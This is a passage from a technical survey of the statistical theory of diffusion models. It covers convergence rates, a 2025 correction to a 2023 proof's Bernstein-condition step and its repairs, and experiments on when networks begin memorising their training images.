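Stéphanovitch and colleagues later removed the loss in the exponent. For three or more dimensions, they prove the rate n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)) up to logarithms and a matching lower bound. Their theorem covers both deterministic samplers and those that add noise at each step, and it also applies to some densities on the whole space. It still requires different networks for different time intervals.

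### Fewer effective dimensions

As in regression, these rates are too slow to be useful for images if d is the number of coordinates. Oko and colleagues therefore also consider data that lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension, whose dimension replaces d in the exponent. For a 20-dimensional subspace and β = 2, halving the Wasserstein distance takes 256 times as much data, compared with 2^1,025 times for 3,072 dimensions.

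Fu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds*, prove the corresponding rate for smooth curved surfaces of dimension d > 2 inside a space of dimension D, again with exponent (β+1)/(2β+d) and no loss. The bound also contains a factor that depends on D and can matter more than the rate. In an earlier theorem by Tang and Yang, this factor is exponential in D, or about 10^1,334 for D = 3,072. Fu and colleagues reduce it to a power of D, but the power can grow in proportion to d. If the power were exactly d = 20, the factor would be about 10^70 for the same D.

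Their comparison also lists a result by Azangulov and colleagues with a factor of only √D, or about 55. That result has a small loss in the exponent, and its estimator must first build local models of the surface from the data. Fu and colleagues don't need these models because their network computes the nearest point on the surface, starting from a finite set of reference points and improving the answer step by step.

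### Leaving out a set of small probability

A small mean-square score error is sufficient but not necessary for good samples. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Diffusion Model Training* gives a simple example. Let 99.9% of the data come from a standard Gaussian and 0.1% from a second Gaussian centred at either −10,000 or 10,000. A sample of 100 points has a 90% chance of containing nothing from the second Gaussian, in which case its side can't be determined. Using the score for the wrong side gives a mean-square error of about 100,000, because the score is off by about 10,000 on 0.1% of the data. Yet the two possible distributions differ by only 0.001 in total variation.

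The paper therefore measures the error outside a set of small probability. A score network is accurate in this sense if

P(‖ŝ(x_t,t) − ∇ log p_t(x_t)‖ ≥ a/σ_t) ≤ δ

for small a and δ. In the example, choosing the wrong side satisfies this condition with δ = 0.01, since the large errors occur with probability of only about 0.001.

Girsanov's theorem no longer gives a useful bound by itself, because the rare errors can make the divergence very large. The proof sets aside the paths that have a large error at any step. If the sampler takes m steps and the probability of a large error is at most δ/m at each step, these paths have a total probability of at most δ by the union bound. On the remaining paths every error is small, so Girsanov's theorem and Pinsker's inequality apply as before. The total variation distance is at most δ plus the distance for the remaining paths.

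The weaker measure also makes learning easier. Consider one noised point, and let e be the network's error there. Let ξ be the target minus the true score, which averages to zero given x_t. The network's excess loss at this point is

‖e − ξ‖² − ‖ξ‖² = ‖e‖² − 2e·ξ.

If e is more than twice as long as ξ, the excess loss is positive whatever the direction of ξ. A huge error at a training point therefore always raises the network's empirical risk relative to that of the true score, and a huge error that occurs at no training point is probably confined to a set of small probability. The proof only has to show that no inaccurate network has a lower empirical risk than an accurate one, so large positive losses do no harm and the networks don't need clipping. Where e is small, the excess loss is bounded with high probability, and Bernstein's inequality applies.

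The noise level also cancels. The target's scatter has a typical squared length of d/σ_t², while an inaccurate network has an average squared error of at least a²δ/σ_t². Both grow at the same rate as the noise vanishes. Taking a union bound over a net of networks with S weights, depth L and weights of size at most B, the paper finds that the required number of data points at one noise level is of order

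d · S · L · log B/(a²δ),

apart from logarithms. This number does not depend on σ_t.

The main theorem combines the noise levels. The goal is a distribution within α in total variation of one that is itself close to the data. "Close" here means a 2-Wasserstein distance (based on squared distances) of at most γ times the root-mean-square length of a data point. With probability 99%, the exact empirical minimiser achieves this if the number of data points is of order

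d² · S · L · log B · log³(1/γ)/α³,

again apart from logarithms.

This bound greatly improves on one that the paper derives from a 2020 result by Block and colleagues. The older bound grows like 1/γ³ and contains the factor (B²S)^L · √L in place of S · L · log B. For a network with 330 weights, three layers and B = 2, the older factor is about four billion and the new one about 690. Reducing γ from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the older bound by 1,000 and the new one by 3.4. However, the new bound grows faster in 1/α than the older one, which grows like 1/α². The paper also shows that no proof could achieve the logarithmic dependence on γ for the mean-square error, because learning the score to the usual mean-square accuracy can require a number of samples that grows like a power of 1/γ.

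The proof doesn't use the 2023 theorem of Oko and colleagues, so the invalid step does not affect it. Syamantak Kumar and Dheeraj Nagaraj found and fixed a separate error in an earlier version.

The theorem's bound does not grow exponentially with d, partly because the theorem assumes that the class contains an accurate score network. Oko and colleagues prove that such a network exists, but in their construction its size can grow exponentially with the dimension for a given accuracy. Even if a network of practical size is accurate enough, the bound is far too large to be useful. For 3,072 coordinates, 100 million weights, 20 layers, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, with log B and the hidden factors set to 1, the formula gives about 10^21 images.

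## A gap in the 2023 proof and its repairs, 2025 to 2026

One step in the 2023 proof bounds the second moment of a network's excess loss by a multiple of its mean. In February 2025, Yakovlev and Puchkin pointed out that the reasoning behind this step requires the excess loss to be nonnegative, but the excess denoising loss can be negative. They concluded that the rates are incorrect in the 2023 paper and in two later papers that cite its theorem, one by Tang and Yang (2024) and one by Azangulov and colleagues. The 2023 rate still holds, because the inequality is true with a constant four times as large, which is enough for the rest of the proof.

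### The invalid step

Let s° be the true score function. The excess loss of a network s at a clean data point x is

Z_s(x) = ℓ(s,x) − ℓ(s°,x),

and by Vincent's identity its average over the data is the mean-square score error. As in regression, the proof takes the sum of the excess losses for each representative in the net and divides it by r_j, whose square is at least the mean of Z_j. Bernstein's inequality then needs a bound on the variance. Oko and colleagues use

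E Z_j² ≤ C · E Z_j ≤ C r_j²,

where C is the ceiling on the loss. Their justification is that the absolute value of Z_j never exceeds C. If Z_j were never negative, this would be enough, because Z_j² would be at most C · Z_j at every point. Where Z_j is negative, however, C · Z_j is negative too and can't bound a square.

For example, suppose a variable equals 1 with probability 0.505 and −1 with probability 0.495. Its absolute value never exceeds 1 and its mean is 0.01, so the same reasoning would limit its second moment to 0.01, but its second moment is actually 1. In the earlier coin example, where the fast rate is impossible, the wrong constant's excess loss under absolute loss has this distribution when the coin's bias γ is 0.005.

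The excess denoising loss is also negative at many points. In the one-parameter example from the first section, the data are standard Gaussian and the true score is −x. The line −0.9x has an excess loss of

0.105 − 0.095x²

at a clean point x. The average is 0.01, but the excess loss is negative whenever x is beyond ±1.05, which happens for 29% of the data. At those points, the wrong line beats the true score. This is possible because the true score is the best prediction on average over all the clean points that could have produced a noised point, and not for each clean point separately.

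The second moment in this example is 0.018, or 1.8 times the mean. For the line −0.99x, the mean falls to 0.0001 and the ratio rises to 1.98. So the ratio stays bounded as the line approaches the true score, even though the excess loss is often negative. This suggests that the reasoning was wrong but an inequality of the same form might still be true.

The rate could still hold even though its proof is invalid. The error does not affect the network built from splines, the upper bound on the loss, the covering lemma or the later step from score error to total variation. Even without a repair to the invalid step, Hoeffding's inequality would still give an estimation error of order sqrt(log N(ε)/n). For d = 2 and β = 2, the score error would then fall like n^(−2/5) instead of n^(−2/3), ignoring logarithms.

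### Factoring the excess loss

The repair starts from the factorisation that proves the Bernstein condition in regression. Write u for the training target −z/σ_t. Then

‖s − u‖² − ‖s° − u‖² = (s − s°) · (s + s° − 2u).

Averaging over the noise and integrating over t gives Z_s(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of an averaged product is at most the product of the averaged squares, so

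Z_s(x)² ≤ A(x) · H(x),

where

- A(x) = ∫ E‖s − s°‖² dt,
- H(x) = ∫ E‖s + s° − 2u‖² dt,

and both expectations run over the noise added to x. Suppose that H(x) is at most c for every clean point. Averaging over the data then gives E Z_s² ≤ c · E A. The average of A is the mean-square score error, which equals E Z_s, so the Bernstein condition holds with constant c. The sign of Z_s doesn't matter, because A is never negative.

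It remains to bound H. Yakovlev and Puchkin do this for data in the unit ball and for score networks of the form

s(x_t,t) = (−x_t + m_t h(x_t,t))/σ_t²,

where h is the output of a neural network, clipped to length 2. The true score has the same form, with h replaced by the average clean point given x_t. The target has it too, with h replaced by the actual clean point x. In the sum s + s° − 2u the noised point x_t therefore cancels, which leaves a vector of length at most 6m_t/σ_t². Squaring this and integrating over time shows that H is at most 36/σ², where σ² is the noise variance at the starting time t_0. (The integral is in fact at most half as large, so 18 would do.)

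A different bound appears in the work of Holk, Strauch and Trottner (2024), in *Statistical guarantees for denoising reflected diffusion models*. They prove the condition with constant 4C for a general family of noising processes. For the denoising loss, this constant follows in a few lines. Since s + s° − 2u is the sum of s − u and s° − u, its squared length is at most 2‖s − u‖² + 2‖s° − u‖². After averaging and integrating, this says that

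H(x) ≤ 2ℓ(s,x) + 2ℓ(s°,x) ≤ 4C,

provided that the ceiling C also applies to the true score. Under this bound, an excess denoising loss could behave like the ±1 variable with mean 0.01 only if C were at least 25.

The choice between the two constants matters when t_0 is small. At t_0 = 0.0001, the first constant is about 180,000. In the Gaussian example from the section on unbounded scores, the ceiling C was about 1,000, so 4C is about 4,000. The first constant grows like 1/t_0, while 4C grows only like a power of log n in the 2023 set-up. That set-up requires t_0 to be a power of 1/n small enough that the first constant would cancel the entire decrease in the estimation error, so only 4C recovers the 2023 rate.

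The factor 4 is close to the best possible. Suppose the data are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and consider only noise levels near t = 3, where x_t carries almost no information about the clean point. Let s be the true score plus 0.005. Its excess loss at a single noise level is about −0.00047 at the clean point 1 and 0.00052 at −1. The mean is 0.000025 and the second moment is 2.5 × 10^(−7). No loss exceeds 0.0030, so the 2023 inequality would limit the second moment to 7.5 × 10^(−8), less than a third of its actual value. If the data are instead spread evenly over [−1,1], the second moment can still exceed the inequality's limit by about a third. So the original inequality can be false, at least when the noise levels are restricted in this way.

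### The 2023 theorem after the repair

With the new constant, Holk and colleagues obtain a corrected version of the theorem. If the ceiling C covers the true score as well as the networks, the expected mean-square score error is at most

2 × (approximation error) + (2C/n) · ((145/9) log N(ε) + 160) + 5ε.

The original had 37/9, 32 and 3 in place of 145/9, 160 and 5. The main change is in the contribution of the largest fluctuation, which quadrupled from 4 to 16. In the Gaussian example with a ceiling of 1,000, the middle term now falls below the error of a network that always outputs zero at about 31 million samples, up from about eight million.

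The original theorem did not explicitly require a ceiling for the true score, but one exists in the 2023 setting. Oko and colleagues showed that the score is at most of order max(r,1)/σ_t at a point r noise standard deviations outside the data cube. Adding noise z to a clean point in the cube moves it at most |z| standard deviations outside in any coordinate. So for every clean point, the true score's squared length is of order 1/σ_t² on average. Integrating over time gives a loss of order log n, which is below the networks' ceiling of order log² n. The rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)) · log¹⁸ n therefore still holds, with a larger hidden constant.

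Yakovlev and Puchkin call the error a critical flaw, while Holk and colleagues call it a small gap that is "not dramatic". The proof was invalid as written, so it did not establish the rate, but the repair takes a few lines and changes no power of n. The repair also applies to the two papers on curved surfaces wherever their ceilings cover the true score, because their estimation bounds come from the same theorem. In a revised version of their paper, Azangulov and colleagues still state their rate and mention a newer proof of generalisation based on the stability of the reverse process.

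One part of the 2023 paper needs a different repair. Oko and colleagues reuse the same step to bound the extra error from drawing noise levels and noise vectors at random, but here they compare the trained network with the best network in the class instead of the true score. Vincent's identity then no longer turns the average excess loss into a squared distance, and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument fails. The coin example shows that a fast rate can be impossible in this kind of comparison, even for squared loss. The proof therefore doesn't establish that one random draw per data point is enough.

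The slower rate can safely be substituted here because more random draws require only more computing time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the additional error is of order sqrt(K/M) for M draws and falls to the estimation error K/n once M reaches n²/K. For n = 10,000 and d = β = 2, this is about 4.6 million draws, or 460 per data point. A training run produces that many draws if it passes over the data several hundred times with fresh noise.

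### Diffusion inside a bounded domain

Holk and colleagues needed the corrected theorem for *reflected* diffusion models. Pixel values have a limited range, but the reverse process of an ordinary diffusion model can leave it, so programmers often clip the samples along the way. The usual theory doesn't account for this clipping. In a reflected diffusion model, the forward process bounces off the boundary of a bounded domain, and its distribution approaches the uniform distribution on that domain. The reverse process starts from a uniform random point and also stays inside the domain.

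The bounded domain simplifies the covering argument because noised points stay inside it, so the proof does not have to truncate space. A cover of the networks gives a cover of the losses at radius ε if its radius is smaller than ε by a factor of order T times the clipping constant. The 2023 proof needed a factor that was a power of n.

The ceiling on the loss is harder to prove because the noise is no longer Gaussian and the training target has no simple formula, only an infinite series. Pointwise bounds on the target are too weak, but the ceiling requires bounding only the squared target, averaged over the noise and integrated over time. Using the equation that governs how the noise spreads, Holk and colleagues show that this integral is at most of order log(1/t_0), the same order as for Gaussian noise.

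The expected total variation distance is then at most of order

n^(−β/(2β+d)) · log³ n · sqrt(log log n).

For a million data points, the logarithmic factors multiply to about 4,300, compared with about 18 billion for the corresponding factor in the 2023 bound, log⁹ n. Much of the improvement comes from a shallower network with smaller weights. Its depth is of order log n · log log n instead of log⁴ n, and its weights are at most a power of n instead of exp(C log⁴ n). However, some of the assumptions are stronger. The smoothness β must be a whole number greater than d/2, and the density must equal a positive constant plus a smooth function that vanishes near the boundary.

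### Densities without a lower bound

The 2023 theorem also assumes that the data density stays above a positive constant on the cube. Data with well-separated clusters violate this assumption, because the density between the clusters is close to zero. Fu and Lee (2025) argue in *Approximation and Generalization Abilities of Score-based Neural Network Generative Models* that Langevin dynamics, an older sampling method that does not use a sequence of noise levels, is already statistically efficient under the 2023 assumptions. A theorem that relies on these assumptions therefore does little to explain why diffusion models work on harder distributions.

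Fu and Lee assume only that the data are *sub-Gaussian*, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian. They describe the 2025 finding as invalidating the proofs of the earlier rates, and they avoid the invalid step by introducing an intermediate target between the network and the true score. Let p̂_t be the density obtained by adding noise to the training points themselves, which is an average of n Gaussians. The intermediate target is the *regularised empirical score*

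∇p̂_t(x)/max(p̂_t(x), ρ),

where ρ is a small positive number. Without ρ, this would be the score of the noised training sample, and it could become very large far from the training points. The lower limit on the denominator keeps it bounded everywhere. Fu and Lee can therefore verify the Bernstein condition for the task of learning this target, and they combine it with a net of networks as before.

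The remaining error is the distance between the intermediate target and the true score. A simple count explains its size. At noise level t, the noise blurs the data over a distance of about σ_t, so roughly nσ_t^d training points influence the estimate at a typical location. The relative error of the estimated density has a square of about 1/(nσ_t^d). Differentiating at the scale σ_t multiplies this by 1/σ_t², which gives a squared score error of order

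1/(nσ_t^(d+2)),

apart from logarithms. Integrating from t_0 onward gives 1/(n t_0^(d/2)), and by Girsanov's theorem the resulting total variation distance is of order n^(−1/2) t_0^(−d/4).

This is the distance to the slightly noisy distribution at time t_0. If the density has smoothness β, with β at most 2 in their theorem for Sobolev classes, stopping at t_0 adds an error of order t_0^(β/2). The two errors are equal when t_0 = n^(−2/(2β+d)), and the total variation distance is then of order

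n^(−β/(2β+d)),

up to logarithms. This is the 2023 rate without the lower bound on the density. For a million data points and d = β = 2, the process stops at t_0 = 0.01, when the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 in each coordinate.

In this proof, the statistical accuracy comes from a kernel density estimate, a classical method that places a smooth bump at every data point. The theorem shows that a trained network can match this method but doesn't show any advantage over it. The networks also have an unusual shape, with width at most of order log³ n and depth at most of order n^(3/d) log n. Ignoring constants, the depth bound allows about 1,300 layers for a million data points in ten dimensions. In two dimensions, the permitted depth grows faster than the number of data points.

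### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The theorem of Fu and Lee still has the full dimension d in the exponent. Yakovlev and Puchkin found the error while studying data with fewer effective dimensions. They model a data point as

X_0 = g(U) + σ_data ξ,

where U is uniformly distributed on the d-dimensional unit cube, g maps the cube into the unit ball of a D-dimensional space, and ξ is standard Gaussian noise in D dimensions. Here β is the smoothness of the map g, not of a density. If d = 1 and D = 2, for example, the data lie on or near a curve in the plane.

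Most earlier theorems for curved surfaces are more restrictive. Tang and Yang, and Azangulov and colleagues, assume that the data lie exactly on a smooth surface without a boundary, with a density bounded above and below on it. The surface must also have positive *reach*, which means that every point within some fixed distance of it has a unique nearest point on it. A figure of eight has zero reach, because points arbitrarily close to the crossing can have two nearest points. Here, the map g may trace a figure of eight or be constant on part of the cube, which puts a positive fraction of the data at a single point before the noise is added.

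The model gives the score a convenient form. At every noise level it equals

(−x_t + m_t f(x_t,t))/(m_t² σ_data² + σ_t²),

where f(x_t,t) is the average of g(U) given the noised point. Since g maps into the unit ball, the length of f never exceeds 1. The network only has to learn this bounded function, and the proof inserts the steep part of the score by hand.

To show that a network of moderate size can do this, Yakovlev and Puchkin divide the d-dimensional cube into cells of side a and replace g in each cell by a Taylor polynomial. The replacement changes the score by a mean-square error of order a^(2β), multiplied by a factor that depends on D and the noise. There are a^(−d) cells, and this number plays the role of K. Within a cell, the calculation depends on the noised point only through a few numbers, such as its distance from the centre of a Gaussian bump. For d = β = 2 there are four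 of these numbers, however large D is, so the hardest part of the network computes functions of four variables instead of D.

For data without noise, the Bernstein condition with constant 36/σ² applies. The same Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also helps with the net. If two networks differ by at most τ on a large enough box, the corresponding losses differ by at most 25τ/σ² at every data point. The union bound then gives a mean-square score error of order

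n^(−2β/(2β+d)),

apart from factors that depend on D, t_0 and log n. The exponent contains the dimension of the cube and not that of the surrounding space.

The other factors are much less favourable. The sample size enters the bound as nσ² instead of n, so at t_0 = 0.01 a million data points count as about 20,000. The bound also contains a power of D. For d = β = 2 the exponent is 15, and with D = 3,072 this factor is about 10^52. For d = 20 the exponent is 51, and the factor is about 10^178.

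Researchers disagree about the corresponding factor in Tang and Yang's theorem. Azangulov and colleagues give it as D^(β+d/2), where β is now the smoothness of the density on the surface. This is about 10^42 for D = 3,072, d = 20 and β = 2. Yakovlev and Puchkin point to coefficients in the proof that may instead be exponential in D, and note that Tang and Yang don't say whether a smaller bound is possible. In the revised version of Azangulov and colleagues' own paper, the score error depends on D only through logarithms, as long as log D is at most a constant times log n.

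### Noisy data and the slower rate

When σ_data is positive, the clean data points are unbounded, so 36/σ² no longer bounds H. Yakovlev and Puchkin leave extending the Bernstein condition to this case as an open problem. Instead, they discard the rare data points far from the surface and apply a concentration inequality to the loss itself.

The loss is never negative, so the reasoning that failed for the excess loss is valid here. If ℓ is between 0 and C, then E ℓ² ≤ C · E ℓ. Bernstein's inequality and the union bound then limit the gap between the expected and the average loss to a multiple of

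sqrt(C · E ℓ · log N(ε)/n),

plus a smaller term. For any a between 0 and 1, this is at most of order

a · E ℓ + C log N(ε)/(an).

The difficulty is the first term, in which a multiplies E ℓ. Even the true score has a substantial denoising loss, because no network can predict the added noise exactly, so E ℓ does not shrink as n grows. In regression without noise, E ℓ would be small for a good network, and so would the bound.

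Choosing a small enough to control this term makes the second term larger. The best choice is of order sqrt(log N(ε)/n), and both terms are then of the same order. The estimation error is thus sqrt(K/n) instead of K/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Setting it equal to the approximation error K^(−2β/d) gives K = n^(d/(4β+d)) and a mean-square score error of order

n^(−2β/(4β+d)).

Chaining would not improve this power of n. For a class of networks with K weights, the metric entropy grows only like K log(1/ε), so Dudley's entropy integral is finite and of order √K. Dividing by √n gives √(K/n) again. Chaining removes some logarithmic factors, but it bounds the largest gap over the whole class and does not use the small variance of nearly correct networks. A rate of K/n requires the Bernstein condition or a substitute.

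For d = β = 2, the slower rate is n^(−2/5), and halving the error takes 5.7 times as much data instead of 2.8 times. The slower rate doubles this factor for every d and β. In high dimensions this makes little difference, since for d = 20 and β = 2 the factors are 128 and 64.

The loss is larger for the generated samples. Stopping the reverse process early adds error, and t_0 cannot be very small because of the factors involving it in the score bound. With the best choice of t_0, Yakovlev and Puchkin obtain a total variation distance of order n^(−β/(6β+d)), apart from logarithms and a power of D. For d = β = 2 this is n^(−1/7), so halving the distance takes 128 times as much data.

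It isn't known whether noisy data require the slower rate. Noise in the data makes the density extremely smooth, so for a fixed D, Yakovlev and Puchkin note, one can construct an estimator whose squared score error at each noise level falls like 1/n, up to logarithms. The constant in this bound probably grows exponentially with D, which would make the bound useless once D is larger than about log n, or about 14 for a million data points. The rate n^(−2β/(4β+d)) could be optimal only if D grows at least as fast as log n, and Yakovlev and Puchkin do not prove a matching lower bound even for that case.

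## Memorisation and the limits of capacity bounds, 2025 to 2026

The rate theorems concern a network that exactly minimises the empirical risk over a class of limited size. Without the limit, sampling with the exact minimiser returns the training points. Networks of practical size are large enough to come close to this minimiser, yet they usually generate new images. Covering bounds are vacuous for such networks, so they can't explain this. Since 2025, several groups have therefore studied the training process.

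### The score of the training sample

The unrestricted minimiser of the empirical risk is the score of a mixture of Gaussians centred at the shrunken training points m_t x_i. This follows from Vincent's identity, because the empirical risk is the expected loss for data that equal each training point with probability 1/n. This minimiser, the *empirical score*, is

Σ w_i(x) · (m_t x_i − x)/σ_t²,

where w_i(x) is proportional to exp(−‖x − m_t x_i‖²/(2σ_t²)) and the weights w_i(x) add up to 1. Each term pulls x toward one shrunken training point. When the noise is much smaller than the distances between these points, one weight is usually close to 1 and the others are negligible.

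In the earlier example with training points −1 and 1, a deterministic sampler moves x with velocity x + s(x,t) as t decreases. If it uses the empirical score and starts at 0.10, it takes the following path.

| Noise level t | Position x | Weight on the training point 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.98 | 100% |

By symmetry, a path that starts at −0.10 ends near −1. Once one weight is close to 1, the distance to the training point shrinks in proportion to σ_t, so stopping at a small t_0 produces a slightly noisy copy. More data doesn't solve the problem in high dimensions because, as Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) recall in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, the empirical score reproduces training points unless n grows exponentially with d.

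The empirical score is also a very poor estimate of the true score. For standard Gaussian data with 3,072 coordinates, 10,000 training points and t = 0.01, the true score has a denoising loss of about 152,000 on both training and new data. The empirical score has practically no loss on the training data, because it recovers the training point that each noised point came from, but its loss on new data is about 14 million. Its mean-square score error is therefore also about 14 million, compared with 3,072 for a network that always outputs zero.

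*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) studies how much lower the training loss is for the empirical score than for the true score. At each noise level, the difference equals the squared gap between the two scores, averaged over noised training points. For data in well-separated clusters, the expected difference at low noise is at least of order d/σ_t², as long as log n is at most of order d. If the network is large enough, a better optimiser will therefore tend to move it away from the true score.

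### Why the rate theorems exclude copying

The rate theorems use a class too small to contain anything close to the empirical score. Up to logarithmic factors, K = n^(d/(2β+d)), which is smaller than n for every dimension d and smoothness β. For d = β = 2 and a million data points, K is about 100.

*Provable Separations* approximates the empirical score with a network of about n non-zero weights, and the true score with one of about ε^(−d/(2β)) for a mean-square error of order ε, both up to logarithmic factors. With d = β = 2, ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000,000, these formulas give a million weights for the empirical score and 100 for the true one. The theorem shows only that the larger size is sufficient, although the paper describes it as a requirement.

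The empirical score is still likely to be harder to represent, because it is much steeper. Its slope halfway between the training points −1 and 1 is about 2,400 at t = 0.01 and about 250,000 at t = 0.001. The true score of standard Gaussian data has slope −1 at every noise level.

The logarithms weaken the explanation at realistic sample sizes. The 2023 construction has about K log⁸K non-zero weights, or 20 million for K = 100 if the hidden constant is 1. A million points in the plane have only two million coordinates, so a network of this size may well be able to store them all. The theorem rules out copying only when its bound is small, which requires far more data than anyone has.

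Practical networks are larger still relative to their data. In a 2026 study using CIFAR-10 images, Marion and Wu trained networks with 3 to 201 million weights on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 images. Even the smallest network with the largest training set would have 183 weights per image. If each weight adds 12.9 to log N(ε), as in the 330-weight example, log N(ε)/n is about 2,400. The bound multiplies this number by the largest possible loss, so it is vacuous, as it was for classifiers.

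### Experiments on CIFAR-10

Marion and Wu wanted a setting in which a network first generates reasonable new images and later copies its training data. Such settings are hard to find because a network trained on very few images copies them without ever generating good new ones, while a network trained on a large dataset doesn't start copying within a practical training time.

They trained U-Nets, a standard type of convolutional network for images, and varied one setting at a time from a default with about 92 million weights and 2,048 images. During training they tracked four quantities:

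- the denoising loss on training images and on 5,120 test images
- the share of generated images that closely match a training image, according to a network built to detect copies
- the *sliced Wasserstein distance* between generated and real images, which averages one-dimensional Wasserstein distances over many directions in a space of image features
- the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares the means and covariances of image features

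They took memorisation to begin at the step where the test loss started to diverge from the training loss. The next table summarises the effects of three settings.

| Change | Onset of memorisation | Best sliced Wasserstein distance before onset |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | Later, in proportion to their number | Better |
| More weights | Earlier | Better |
| More images per training step | Earlier, in inverse proportion | Worse |

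Higher learning rates also gave better samples before the onset of memorisation. These results are hard to reconcile with an explanation based only on the number of weights per image. Adding images and removing weights both lower this ratio and delay memorisation, but adding images improves the samples, while removing weights makes them worse.

The sample distances could not detect copying. Throughout training, the generated images were about as far from the test images as from the training images, even after the network had started to copy. By the triangle inequality, the two distances can differ by at most the distance between the training and test sets, which is small because both come from the same distribution. The test loss does detect the onset of memorisation, but it is a poor measure of the images' visual quality.

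The sample distances fell, rose and fell again for both training and test images, whereas Marion and Wu had expected them to fall until memorisation began and then rise. In the middle phase, the network had a low training loss but generated images far from both sets. The cause is unknown. One possible explanation is that networks learn to remove large and small amounts of noise at different speeds, but splitting the loss by noise level revealed no meaningful pattern. The effect didn't appear in similar experiments on the larger ImageNet collection.

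### The case against capacity arguments

Marion and Wu doubt that arguments about the size of the function class will explain the practical success of diffusion models. One of their two reasons is that the gap between the distances to training and test images doesn't measure closeness to the true distribution. This is correct, but the theorem of Oko and colleagues bounds the distance to the true distribution directly. A total variation bound below 1 would rule out exact copying, because the total variation distance between a distribution on finitely many points and any density is 1. Marion and Wu accept that a fast enough convergence rate would show that a model does more than copy.

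Their other reason, a much stronger one, is that standard networks have the capacity to memorise their training data. The rate theorems assume exact or nearly exact minimisation of the empirical risk, which in a large enough network produces a model that reproduces its training data. The theorems therefore can't extend to such networks unless the proof replaces exact minimisation with something closer to what training does.

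The theorems show how accurate an estimate from n data points can be, and that score networks can reach this accuracy up to logarithmic factors. They can be defended as results about achievable accuracy, not about what a given training run will find. Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, likewise describe the theorems as existence results that leave the error of the trained network unknown. This defence is sound, but it means that the success of large networks needs another explanation.

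### Copying takes longer with more data

Two groups independently found that the number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the training set. Ending training before that point is early stopping in the usual sense.

Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on n small greyscale photographs of faces, with n between 128 and 32,768. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A network with four million weights produced good images after about 100,000 steps, regardless of n, and began copying after about 300n steps, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images. Wider networks reached both stages sooner, in proportion to their width. The largest network was four times as wide as the smallest and needed about a quarter as many steps. All the networks therefore needed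 roughly the same number of training images for a safe interval between the two stages, although the tests covered only networks with one to 16 million weights.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, observed the same proportionality in networks with about 500 million weights, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. On the largest set, the network had about 30,000 weights per image. When training stopped at the onset of memorisation, none of the generated images were copies and the FID was 5.4, its lowest value during the run. When training continued on smaller sets, the share of copies eventually reached 100%. The proportionality also held for a text diffusion model.

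In another experiment, they trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces and started both samplers from the same random noise. Before memorisation, the two networks generated nearly identical images, so the function they had learned depended very little on which faces were in the training set. Later in training, the images diverged and came to resemble each network's own training set.

A toy calculation shows why copying takes longer with more data. Suppose a network must learn one coefficient a that affects its output everywhere and n coefficients b_i that each affect it only near the i-th training point. All the correct values are 1, and the loss is

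(1 − a)² + (1/n) Σ (1 − b_i)².

Gradient descent with step size 0.01 reduces the error in a by 2% per step, but the error in each b_i by only 2%/n. Starting from zero, a reaches 0.5 after about 34 steps. Each b_i reaches 0.5 after about 35,000 steps if n = 1,000 and about 350,000 if n = 10,000. Favero and colleagues make this argument precise for *kernel regression*, a method that approximates the training of very wide networks. At low noise, the part of the empirical score around one training point affects only 1/n of the noised data. Learning it takes time at least of order n/σ^ν, where σ is the noise level and ν depends on the kernel.

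The experimental results conflict on the role of repetition, and the papers don't reconcile them. Marion and Wu, like Favero and colleagues, found that the number of steps before copying starts is still proportional to n when every step uses the whole training set. Each step then shows the network every image once, so with a larger set the network sees each image more times before it starts copying. Favero and colleagues conclude that the number of steps matters, not how often the network sees an image. But in Marion and Wu's runs with 16 to 128 images per step, the number of steps was proportional to n divided by the number of images per step, so copying started after roughly the same number of passes over the data, whatever n was.

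When data are scarce, early stopping can end training before a network has learned all the rules behind the data. Favero and colleagues trained a network on 1,024 strings from an artificial grammar that takes about 10,000 strings to learn completely. Before the network began copying training strings, it had learned the rules for short-range patterns but not the deepest rules. Its output followed the deepest rules only when it reproduced training strings.

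### Which images a network copies

According to Marion and Wu, large diffusion models don't memorise their training data because the time needed to copy a large dataset exceeds any reasonable training budget. They consider the question largely settled. But image generators such as Stable Diffusion do reproduce some of their training images, as Bonnaire and colleagues acknowledge. We can't identify which images are at risk of being reproduced from a rule about when memorisation begins on average.

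Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, argue that the density of training data around an image determines whether a diffusion model memorises it. The empirical score is the score of a kernel density estimate, with a Gaussian bump at every training point. Let p(x) be the probability that a data point lies within one bump's width of x. On average, np(x) of the n training points lie within that distance. If this number is large, the bumps blend into a smooth density, and if it is far below 1, any bump in the region is isolated. For simplified bumps with a sharp edge, they prove that the transition between these two cases becomes abrupt in high dimensions, when n grows exponentially with the dimension.

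In experiments on CIFAR-10, networks copied isolated images more often than images with many close neighbours. As the training set grew, copying disappeared first where the data were dense, so a single network could generate both copies and new images. Copying was also more common in classes with more varied images. The mean-square score error averages over dense and sparse regions, so a small value doesn't rule out copying of a few rare images.

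### Fast and slow directions in training

The toy calculation assumed that the shared and local parts of the score are separate coefficients. In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) show how a similar separation arises in a neural network. They study a matrix whose entries measure how much a training step on one noised training point changes the network's output at another. In very wide networks whose weights barely move, this matrix stays constant during training. Its eigenvectors are then patterns that the network learns independently, each at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue.

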